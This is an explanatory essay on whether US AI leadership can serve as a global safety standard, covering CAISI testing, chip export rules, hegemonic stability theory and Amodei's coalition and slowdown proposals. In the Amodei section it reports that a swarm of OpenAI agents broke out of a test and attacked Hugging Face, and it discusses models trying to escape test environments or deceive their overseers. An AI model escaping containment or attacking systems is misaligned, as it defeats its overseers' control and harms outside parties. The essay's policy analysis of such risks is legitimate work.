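# Whether American AI leadership can serve as a universal standard for global AI safety

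## The question and its terms

The United States government holds that the country that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) will also write the rules for it. In the summer of 2026, its AI website carried the claim that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". The claim appeared above a summary of the *AI Action Plan*, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. "Ecosystem" here includes chips, data centres, models, applications and their users. American officials usually add that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous AI.

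On its own, the line on the website is a forecast about influence. It may well come true, but that would not settle what would give one state the right to bind everyone else to rules it shaped around its own interests, or whether those rules would make people safer. These two questions can have different answers. A country that copies foreign aircraft-safety rules may have safer flights even though it had no vote on their content, while a treaty signed by every state can be too weak to prevent a single accident. Showing that American standards would work therefore does not show that anyone is obliged to obey them.

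### Who builds frontier models, and who tests them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build most of them, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are some months behind. Many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their makers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and change the model. Which country has the largest ecosystem depends on what one counts. Drawing on reporting by Fortune, Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power, a White House figure. Kumari also reports that Chinese open models made up 41 per cent of the previous year's downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a larger share than American models had. Third states, meaning countries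 other than the United States and China, mostly buy or download what companies in those two countries have built.

In Washington the testing falls largely to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its scientists examine unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, as Financial Express reported in *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The companies agree to this testing, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announces three such agreements. CAISI cannot stop a release. This year its director resigned after three months. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report by The Information that the administration planned to put three senior CAISI officials under White House control.

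In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). According to the order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the new term better "captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. CAISI's official name on NIST's website is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though NIST still lists assessments there under the old abbreviation. The order changes only the vocabulary. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that SI in the order covers exactly the technologies that federal law already calls AI, whereas researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.

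Three bodies outside the United States are mentioned as often. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British technology ministry, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and, like CAISI, has no power to block them. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal power to enforce the sections of the EU's AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. The United Nations has a scientific panel of forty experts that reports on what research has established about AI's risks and benefits, but does not test models or regulate anyone.

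### Three senses of "standard"

When American officials speak of setting the world's standards, they can mean a technical standard, a binding rule or a market default.

A technical standard is a published specification or test method that others can choose to follow, while a binding rule is a requirement backed by law or sanction. In the usual international vocabulary, a standard could be either mandatory or voluntary. Decades ago, the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which binds WTO members, reserved "standard" for documents with which compliance is not mandatory and called the mandatory kind "technical regulations". The general definition of a standard, as the Croatian standards institute HZN reproduces it, requires consensus, but the WTO definition also covers documents adopted without it.

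A market default is a product or practice that becomes usual because most people buy it or build on it. Engineers call this a de facto standard, which Electronic Design's *What's The Difference Between De Jure And De Facto Standards?* contrasts with those that a formal organisation ratifies. Much American policy aims to create such defaults. According to the government's summary of *America's AI Action Plan*, the United States must "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world". GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief* reported that when the plan came out, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expected exports of American chips, cloud services, models and applications to give the world a common language for regulating AI.

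One example can illustrate all three senses. Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how well it can hack. Testers place the model in a sealed-off network, give it tools and a set of target systems with known weaknesses, and count how many it breaks into.

As a technical standard, the test is a document that fixes the targets, the tools, the scoring method and the number of attempts, since a model that gets a hundred tries will look more dangerous than one that gets a single try. NIST has started on documents of this general type. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments, until the end of March 2026, on draft practices for automated tests of language models. A laboratory in Seoul could follow such a document and compare its results with those from California, or it could ignore the document.

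If the standard is a binding rule, developers must run the test. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, wherever the company has its headquarters. The Act does not prescribe a particular hacking test, but its accompanying code of practice lists offensive hacking among the risks developers should assess. A developer that neglects its duties can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is more.

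As a market default, the test comes with the product a foreign customer buys. A bank in Lagos that buys access to an American model may get one that American testers have examined and whose developer has fixed the problems they found. The bank pays nothing extra, and Nigeria's regulators don't have to do anything. This gives the bank some protection, but nobody is obliged to provide it. If the developer stops submitting its models or the US government changes the test, the bank may never find out.

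The American government's test of AI models' hacking abilities can spread abroad only as a market default, through the use of American products. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, Trump told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly gives no authority for a mandatory licence, so the test is not a binding rule. Nor is it a technical standard, because foreign laboratories cannot follow a method they cannot read,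 although officials may share assessments with developers and researchers where they see fit. An open-weight model from China need never undergo the test. Z.ai published its GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and NIST lists CAISI's assessment of it as completed after the release.

The three senses do influence one another. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, members must, with some exceptions, base technical regulations for products on the relevant international standard where one exists, and a regulation that follows such a standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A state that gets its preferred method adopted as an international standard can thus shape other states' laws. But the agreement counts a body as international only if all WTO members can join it, so NIST, an American agency, could not qualify alone. The International Trade Centre's *International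 standards* also lists openness and impartiality among the principles for making such standards. It is also unclear how far these rules apply to AI, because the agreement covers goods but not services, and most customers use frontier models over the internet.

### Safety and national security

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI to anyone, including accidents and loss of human control. National security means protecting one state, its people and its power from threats. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lists national security and the protection of human health or safety as separate reasons for regulating a product.

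A model that helps a terrorist group make a contagious pathogen threatens both global safety and American national security, since the outbreak would kill Americans along with everyone else. If an American chatbot gave parents in Tanzania wrong doses of a children's medicine because its makers hardly tested it in Swahili, children could die, but no state's security would be at stake. Conversely, if a rival navy planned its supply lines with a dependable, well-tested model, American planners would regard the model as a threat even though it caused no accidents and stayed under control.

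NIST's description of CAISI's duties includes both kinds of work. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", where a good test can also protect people in other countries. It is also to assess the abilities of rivals' systems and the state of international competition, which serves the United States. NIST's examples do not include loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, although this would threaten the United States as much as any other country and a security agency therefore has reason to study it. According to Kumari, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, names loss of control as one of two major risks.

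Officials have been removing the word "safety" from the names of AI bodies. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart replaced "safety" with "security" in February 2025. NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside partners, now the Artificial Intelligence Consortium. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) cites NIST's explanation that the group has expanded its goals to innovation and adoption. The new names are weak evidence that the work itself has changed, and NIST said that the consortium would continue some of what it did before. Official wording can also shift between security and military power. The government's website refers to "security benefits" for the winner, while the plan itself, as reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), refers to "military benefits".

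### Power, authority and universality

Power over rules is the ability to make others comply with them, while legitimate authority is a right to make rules that others have a duty to follow. A government that controls the supply of advanced chips can attach conditions to every sale, and buyers with no other supplier will accept them. Their acceptance is evidence of the government's power, but theories of authority differ on whether buyers who evade the conditions do wrong.

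CAISI's mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards", in NIST's words. The Commerce Department's earlier version had the same aim, with "AI" for "SI". Dominance in this sense need not involve coercion; a country can dominate a standards committee by sending the best engineers. Political philosophers use the related word "domination" for something worse, being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot check. Export restrictions illustrate this risk. In June 2026, Financial Express reported, the Commerce Department temporarily imposed restrictions affecting Anthropic after a dispute that involved the company's models and the Pentagon. Such measures can cut off foreign users over a dispute they had no part in, and those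 users have no vote or court through which to object.

A standard can also be widely used without being universal. Most of the world could run on American models while some countries refuse them and others cannot get them. A universal standard applies to everyone, and on a stricter reading everyone affected also had some way to take part in making it. The American government does not claim the stricter kind. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* reports that Kratsios spoke at the February 2026 summit of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty". That position is hard to reconcile with a plan to set the world's standards, unless those standards are market defaults, which need buyers but no world authority.

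The benefits of AI safety may not reach every country. A global public good is a benefit that no country can be shut out of and that one country's use does not reduce. The absence of an engineered pandemic is a global public good, and a published test method is close to one. Access to a tested American model is not, because the seller or the American government can withhold it.

### Four positions

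The main positions differ over who should make the rules.

- **American primacy:** the United States should stay clearly ahead of all other states (which is what "primacy" means), because the rules and the protection will follow from its lead.
- **A coalition of democracies:** democratic states should hold the lead together and agree on rules among themselves before they bargain with anyone else.
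- **Rules made by all states:** since AI can harm people in every country, only a process open to every country can produce rules that bind them all.
- **An agreement between the United States and China:** the two states whose companies build nearly all frontier models should restrain each other first, because no rule will hold without them.

All four involve disagreement about the technological lead, meaning how far one country's best models are ahead of its rivals' in months or in measured capability. Some proposals combine elements of the four. According to Kumari, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually an arrangement that includes authoritarian governments. He also wants the democracies to keep their lead over China while this happens.

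## The case for American primacy

Supporters of American primacy expect one country to dominate AI and think everyone will be safer if that country is the United States. The Trump administration set out this position in the AI Action Plan. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the plan to Kratsios, the White House science adviser; David Sacks, then the president's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. Their introduction, which CNAS, a Washington think tank, has reprinted with comments from its staff, compares AI to the space race and sets the goal of making American chips, models and applications "the gold standard for AI worldwide". When the plan came out, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted Rubio as wanting America to set "the technological gold standard worldwide"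 and the world to keep running on American technology, which would make that technology the market default.

Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI and would not allow it (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026). He had also rejected "globalist" control in September (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). In Shenzhen he acknowledged risks, calling the technology "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that need careful management. He objects to other countries, or bodies they control, managing those risks.

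The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent framed the argument in terms of safety. He told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already being used in cyberattacks. Reuters reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). The Action Plan had already hinted at how such a defence might work. It said that because America leads, the risks in American frontier models are likely to preview what adversaries will soon have.

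Suppose an American laboratory discovers in June that its new model can find a certain kind of flaw in banking software, and a freely downloadable Chinese model matches that ability the following January. Banks then have seven months to find and repair the flaws before attackers can look for them just as easily. The lead protects banks only if someone repairs the flaws in that time, and a bank in Jakarta benefits only if it gets the repairs or access to the American model.

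### The argument in premises

No official has laid the argument out step by step, but the statements fit together roughly like this:

1. Some state will lead in AI.
2. The leader's technology carries its standards to the countries that use it.
3. If the United States does not lead, China probably will.
4. International bodies are too slow, or too open to capture by particular states and companies, to supply the standards instead.
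5. So American primacy is the safest outcome available.

The first four claims are empirical, although calling influence "capture" also involves a judgement about whose influence is improper. The conclusion needs one more claim, that people would be safer under American leadership than under Chinese leadership or with no leader. This is partly empirical, because one can count accidents and attacks, and partly a value judgement, because the administration includes censorship among the harms. The Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, which might not matter to a Malaysian hospital choosing a model to read X-rays.

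Some state will come first on any measure, but the case for primacy requires one country to be ahead in enough of the technology, for long enough, that others build on its products. Leadership could instead be split between countries. In 2025 Caleb Withers of CNAS wrote that Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and use, while the Action Plan claimed an American lead in data centres, hardware and models overall. A company could rent American chips, run a Chinese model on them and follow European law. Supporters of primacy can reply that chips matter most, because nobody can train or run a large model without them. Bessent, who is hardly a neutral judge, said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry. Even if he is right, Chinese models became popular despite that handicap, so a lead in chips does not guarantee a lead in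 the models people choose.

History supports the claim that technology carries its maker's standards. In *The AI Cold War has begun and America cannot afford to lose*, the American publisher Steve Forbes argues that the United States set the rules for aviation, computing and finance in the twentieth century. With AI, a firm that builds its customer service on a model inherits the model's refusals, its security settings and the results of the developer's tests. Its staff learn the developer's tools, and switching becomes expensive.

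Users can, however, adopt a technology without keeping the values built into it. Michael Depp, another of the CNAS commentators, wanted the government to support people who release Chinese models with the party's talking points and censorship trained out. If Americans can do that to a Chinese open-weight model, foreign users can remove the safeguards from an American one. A defender of the premise would answer that most users never change the defaults, and that customers cannot retrain a closed model at will because its developer keeps the parameters. But Forbes, who supports primacy, concedes that closed models may spread more slowly. Poorer countries may have to choose between expensive American services hosted abroad and cheap Chinese systems that they can run at home. Their governments would then have the most reason to avoid the models that carry American standards most reliably. Forbes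 and the Action Plan both want more American open-weight models, which would help sales but make the standards easier to remove.

China has offered an alternative to American leadership. At the APEC summit in South Korea a year before the Shenzhen meeting, after Trump had left early, Xi Jinping proposed a global body to govern AI (Regan, 2025, *China's Xi in the limelight at Pacific summit*, CNN). Forbes expects Chinese models to encode censorship and surveillance, and says that DeepSeek's are easy to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safety rules.

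Many governments would rather depend on neither country. According to Lawfare, an American journal of law and security, Indian officials have said clearly that their AI programmes are meant to reduce dependence on foreign infrastructure. Kratsios answered this in New Delhi in February 2026, calling complete self-containment "unrealistic for any country" because the technology has many complex layers, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*. He is probably right about advanced chips and frontier models. But a country that imports all its cars still sets its own speed limits, and one that must buy AI from abroad can likewise write its own rules for it. China is a plausible rival supplier, but that does not show it would write everyone's rules if America did not.

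The complaint about international bodies is the most specific part of the official case. The plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names the United Nations, the G7, the G20, the International Telecommunication Union and several others. It argues that too many of their efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have been influenced by Chinese companies trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Kratsios was blunter in New Delhi, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI," as quoted in Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). There is also evidence that such bodies are slow. APEC has only 21 members and its decisions are not binding, yet Regan reported that its leaders have had trouble reaching consensus.

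These bodies are weak partly because powerful states keep them so. If the country with most of the world's computing power refuses to take part in global rules, it cannot cite their absence to justify going without them. Under the plan, American diplomats must also use their position in the same bodies to promote approaches that "reflect American values". Chinese officials might well call this capture. Depp pointed out that the United States had itself proposed vague codes, such as a political declaration on military AI.

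Supporters of primacy reasonably reply that, even with full American cooperation, a global regulator would need the consent of China and Russia and would have no enforcement power of its own. Its rules might therefore restrain only the states that were already careful. This argument is strongest against binding rules and much weaker against shared technical standards, which need competent engineers and willing users but not enforcement.

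Even if all four premises hold, primacy might not be the safest outcome, because it could leave much of the world reliant on a few American models. In *A Deeper Dive*, written for the think tank ORF America, Box warns that "monocultures are risky" and that a well-coordinated system with backups may be stronger. One undiscovered flaw could affect hospitals in forty countries at once. However, a developer that hosts its own model can repair it once for every customer, whereas forty separately modified copies would each need a repair. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether the developer or an attacker finds the flaw first.

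Outside the government, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports American leadership on terms that partly meet Box's objection. Its Commission on AI agrees that recent advances in hacking ability make the American lead urgent, but it wants that leadership to rest on public trust and urges the United States to build up its partners' capacity to develop and govern AI. This arrangement would look less like the primacy of one state as those partners became able to do more by themselves.

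### Export packages

The administration spreads American standards by selling technology and by restricting sales. Its sales effort centres on "full-stack" packages, which cover every layer of an AI system, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The Action Plan directed the Commerce Department to gather proposals from groups of companies that could supply the full stack. Once Commerce has chosen a group, agencies such as the Export-Import Bank, which finances foreign purchases of American goods, help arrange deals. The deals must meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards", so an American rule can apply to a foreign health ministry through a purchase contract, without a treaty or a parliamentary vote.

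Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS traces this design to the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which often beat Western competitors in building 4G and 5G networks by offering equipment, financing and support together. His colleague Janet Egan saw another advantage. She wrote that American companies had concentrated on ever more capable models and invested too little in practical applications, which many foreign buyers want most. A package that includes a working crop-disease or tax-collection system might sell where access to a model alone would not.

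The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration launched the resulting American AI Exports Program in October 2025 and runs it, according to ExecutiveGov. Michael Kratsios presented the programme at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He began by recalling that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris a year earlier to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He then told the audience that "the gold standard in AI is made in America", as quoted in Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

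According to the White House, he said that buyers could build on American technology and still keep sensitive data inside their borders, so he was not asking India to accept dependence. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* lists the new initiatives he announced, including financing for foreign buyers, partly through a World Bank fund, and a NIST project on standards for AI agents. These agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The financing could make American technology the default in foreign markets, and the NIST project could produce technical standards.

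Brookings took the speech as a sign that Washington was willing to adapt its offer to local needs. Lawfare reports that Kratsios had spoken to Congress of "modular" packages, whose parts buyers can presumably combine as they like. This makes the offer more attractive but weakens the standard, because buyers can avoid American rules by leaving out the parts of the stack that carry them.

Buyers also have to trust the seller. Chilukuri noted that foreign governments already worried about depending on American cloud companies, and that public talk of "dominance" conflicts with asking allies to build on American technology. Another CNAS researcher, Geoff Gertz, wrote that the administration's trade policy had raised doubts about whether the United States was a reliable partner. Neither opposed the export programme, but both thought its success would depend on American behaviour in other areas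 that the Commerce Department's export staff cannot control.

### Chip licences

The restrictions come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which decides who may receive advanced American chips. A seller needs a licence to ship them to certain destinations or owners. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement covers companies headquartered in China and other countries under an American arms embargo, even when the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement dates from November 2023.

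The United States has also loosened some export controls. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China. Exporters must certify, among other things, that the United States has enough of the product, that the recipient has adequate security, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has verified the chip's performance (Federal Register, 2026). In November, Bessent said that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy.

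The rule of November 2026 extends the controls to third states. BIS filed it on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day of Trump's speech in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it does two main things:

- **Remote access:** sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals the power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
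- **Five countries:** advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence, because BIS sees a higher risk there that chips will end up with forbidden users. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files reports.

Before the rule, a Chinese developer that could not import the chips it wanted could rent time on them in another country, such as Malaysia. The rule is meant to stop this, and Commerce said that the National Security Council and Bessent's own department, the Treasury, had written it. If the American lead protects people, as Bessent argues, the rule does so too by preserving that lead.

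The rule also burdens countries that are not rivals. In Malaysia, a data centre with an American parent company can receive chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one has to wait for permission from Washington. That permission depends partly on how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. Countries that tolerate evasion may face restrictions on their exports to the United States. Foreign companies may comment on the rule until January 2027, two months after it took effect. The rule is hard to reconcile with the "strategic autonomy" that Kratsios offered in New Delhi.

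The rule also does little to spread safety standards. The review criteria that Asianet Newsable reports concern diversion and enforcement, and a licence does not depend on whether the recipient tests its models for dangerous abilities. Developers with American headquarters qualify for the exemption regardless of their safety practices, but even a careful Brazilian developer needs a licence.

Other states can also resist. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures. Emily Kilcrease of CNAS had warned in 2025 that controls reaching into other countries are the hardest to enforce and the easiest to evade, and she preferred rewards for governments that cooperate, such as faster licensing. The Action Plan relied more on pressure. It called for allies to copy American controls and not to "backfill",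 which means selling goods that American companies are barred from selling. Against allies that backfilled, it proposed tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which the United States claims control over some foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology.

### Hegemonic stability theory

The official case does not explain why one leader would protect the world better than several states acting together. International relations scholars answer with hegemonic stability theory, in which a hegemon is a state powerful enough to uphold rules among other states. The theory goes back to the economic historian Charles Kindleberger, who argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country acted as stabiliser. Britain was no longer able to take on the role, and the United States was unwilling. A stabiliser would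 have kept its market open to goods nobody else would buy, lent abroad during the slump and supplied cash in a panic.

Kindleberger later described such stability as a public good, which each country is tempted to let others provide. A very large country may gain so much from it that providing it alone is still worthwhile.

Suppose that seven states would benefit from a service that finds dangerous weaknesses in AI models and publishes the repairs. The service costs $30 billion a year and would prevent damage worth $100 billion, with $40 billion of that benefit going to the largest state and $10 billion to each of the other six. Only the largest state would save more than the full cost, so only it will fund the service alone. The first two rows of the table compare that result with having no service. The last two show what happens if the largest state can make the others pay.

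| Arrangement | Large state's net gain | Each small state's net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Large state pays alone | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Large state charges each small state 8 | 58 | 2 | 70 |
| Large state charges each small state 12 | 82 | −2 | 70 |

If the large state's benefit falls to 28 while each of the others now gains 12, the large state will no longer pay for the service alone, even though the service costs only 30 and is still worth 100 to the group. In this theory, a shared service may therefore go unfunded when the leading state declines, which resembles Kindleberger's account of Britain. For AI, this is a reason to want one state to have a very large stake in safety.

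The political scientist Duncan Snidal challenged the theory in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). One of his objections is that a small group can replace the hegemon. After the decline in the example, the large state could pay 22 and one smaller state 8, leaving them with net gains of 6 and 4. If either left, the service would end, because neither would pay for it alone. The bargain may still be hard to reach, because each of the six smaller states would prefer to let another one pay the 8 and receive the full 12 without paying. But the service can continue even when the large state is no longer willing to pay for all of it.

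Snidal also pointed out that a leader may be strong enough to make others pay. It cannot charge for the published repairs, which anyone can use, but it could threaten to cut off access to chips. If a small state would lose 15 without chips, it will pay 12 for a service worth 10 to it. Paying leaves it 2 worse off than if the service did not exist, but refusing would leave it 5 worse off, because it would keep the repairs and lose the chips. The total gain from the service is still 70, but six of the seven states are worse off than without it. Instead of demanding money, the leader could require other governments to copy American export controls or leave American companies unregulated. Whether a hegemon benefits everyone therefore depends on how it uses its power, and the theory does not guarantee that it will use it well.

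The theory fits the administration's policy poorly in other ways. Kindleberger's leader tolerates free riders, whereas the Action Plan seeks to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Any fix published to help Brazil would also be available to China. The theory also requires a leader with a large stake in safety, which need not be the state with the best models. Nor is size enough, since in Kindleberger's own example the United States of the 1930s was rich enough to act as stabiliser but declined to. Today, US government tests of frontier models, including those under the executive order of June 2026, are voluntary for developers.

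Robert Keohane, who gave the theory its name, argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that cooperation can continue after the leader weakens, because institutions are easier to maintain than to create. Once states have a forum, agreed procedures and a record of who has kept their promises, new bargains are easier to reach and cheating is easier to notice. If the seven states had run their service through a joint laboratory from the start, they would already have known how much each one benefited when the large state asked them to help pay for it.

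By Keohane's reasoning, a leader that wants its standards to last should build institutions while it is still strong, but the administration rejects global institutions. A defender of primacy could answer that market defaults also last, since engineers often keep using a file format long after its inventor has lost the market. But a file format can stay the same for decades, while tests of AI models have to change with each new generation, and someone has to keep paying for them.

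## The case for a coalition of democracies

Several countries together can more easily pay for tests that change with every generation of models. Democracies already share the work of making AI chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company behind the Claude models, credits the American lead in computing power partly to firms in other democracies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips that American companies design, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands, and Samsung in South Korea supplies memory. The United States would find it much harder to keep such chips from China if these countries refused to help.

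Supporters of a coalition want democratic states, with the United States at the centre, to hold the lead in AI together and use part of it to gain time for safety work. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues urged the United States to work with its allies for a "democratic advantage" in frontier AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has developed the fullest version of the case in a series of essays. The circle of supporters is fairly small; Amodei thanked two of the paper's four authors for comments on one of his essays.

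### Amodei's argument from 2024 to 2026

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, was mostly about what AI could do for medicine and prosperity. But one passage, which the newsletter Transformer quoted, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and offer a share in AI's benefits as a carrot to countries that supported it. According to *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, it would gain this advantage by controlling the supply chain, scaling up quickly and blocking authoritarian states' access to chips and chipmaking machines.

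In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei explained his fear of autocracies more fully. Today's dictators need police, soldiers and censors, who sometimes refuse orders, and he argued that AI could do their work without refusing. He also thought that a country whose AI helped to build the next, better AI might gain a permanent lead. A balance of power between blocs would not satisfy him, because each bloc could still repress its own people. He therefore opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to China's rulers. He compared the argument that such sales spread American technology to selling North Korea nuclear weapons and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

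In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei then proposed that coalition members share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other, spread AI's economic benefits among themselves and reject AI-powered repression. They would also coordinate their rules on cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so that a company could meet compatible standards in every member state. For the United States, he proposed binding rules modelled on aviation regulation, which would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block a release. Each state would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit others that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined.

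In September 2026 Amodei changed his mind about the speed of AI development. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was increasingly building its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. If a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he wrote, they could greatly reduce the danger. In 2023 he had seen little use for extra time because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, but researchers can now study that behaviour directly.

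### The three steps

The first step is to place outside evaluators in each frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help judge how it trains its models. Suppose a company has promised to stop any training run in which a model tries to escape its test environment. An evaluator inside the company can read the logs and question the engineers to find out whether a model tried to escape, but an outside tester who receives the finished model months later cannot tell. Amodei compares this to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

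Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on the same day that "we will do the same" (Financial Express, *‘We must slow the pace’*). By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The companies can withdraw these promises. The evaluators' list of tasks does not include halting a training run, so their influence depends on who reads their reports. Amodei wants governments to make the arrangement compulsory for every frontier company.

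In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law is an obstacle, because if three American companies agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a prosecutor could treat them as a cartel restricting supply. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei therefore wants an antitrust waiver. In November he also outlined a law with "speed limits" on AI systems' self-improvement, which would spare the companies from needing their own agreement. Either approach needs the US government's support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down, so the United States, the coalition's central member, currently rejects the coalition's main purpose.

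The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, above all China. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei describes four levels of ambition for this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he had called himself a sceptic about most international cooperation on AI but saw some hope on biological weapons, since dictators do not want mass bioterrorism either. In his November essay, he wants the United States to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls".

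Amodei insists on chip controls because slowing down would let rivals catch up. If American companies took two years over progress that would otherwise take one, they would gain a year for safety work, but their lead over a rival that kept its old speed would shrink by a year. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead, which is probably not enough to absorb that loss. The company argued that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could help to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That would roughly cover the year or two that Amodei asks for, but the United States does not have such a lead yet.

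The slowdown may be less of a disadvantage than this arithmetic implies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese laboratories learn a great deal from new American models. When American companies hold a model back for testing, their rivals have to wait for it too.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Amodei would profit from parts of his own plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a stock-market listing, and The New Indian Express puts the expected value above two trillion dollars. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) adds that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow. Limits on progress could protect Anthropic's lead, and curbs on chips and distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors.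 Transformer similarly noted in 2024 that *Machines of Loving Grace* appeared while Anthropic was raising money, but it thought the essay was more than a sales pitch.

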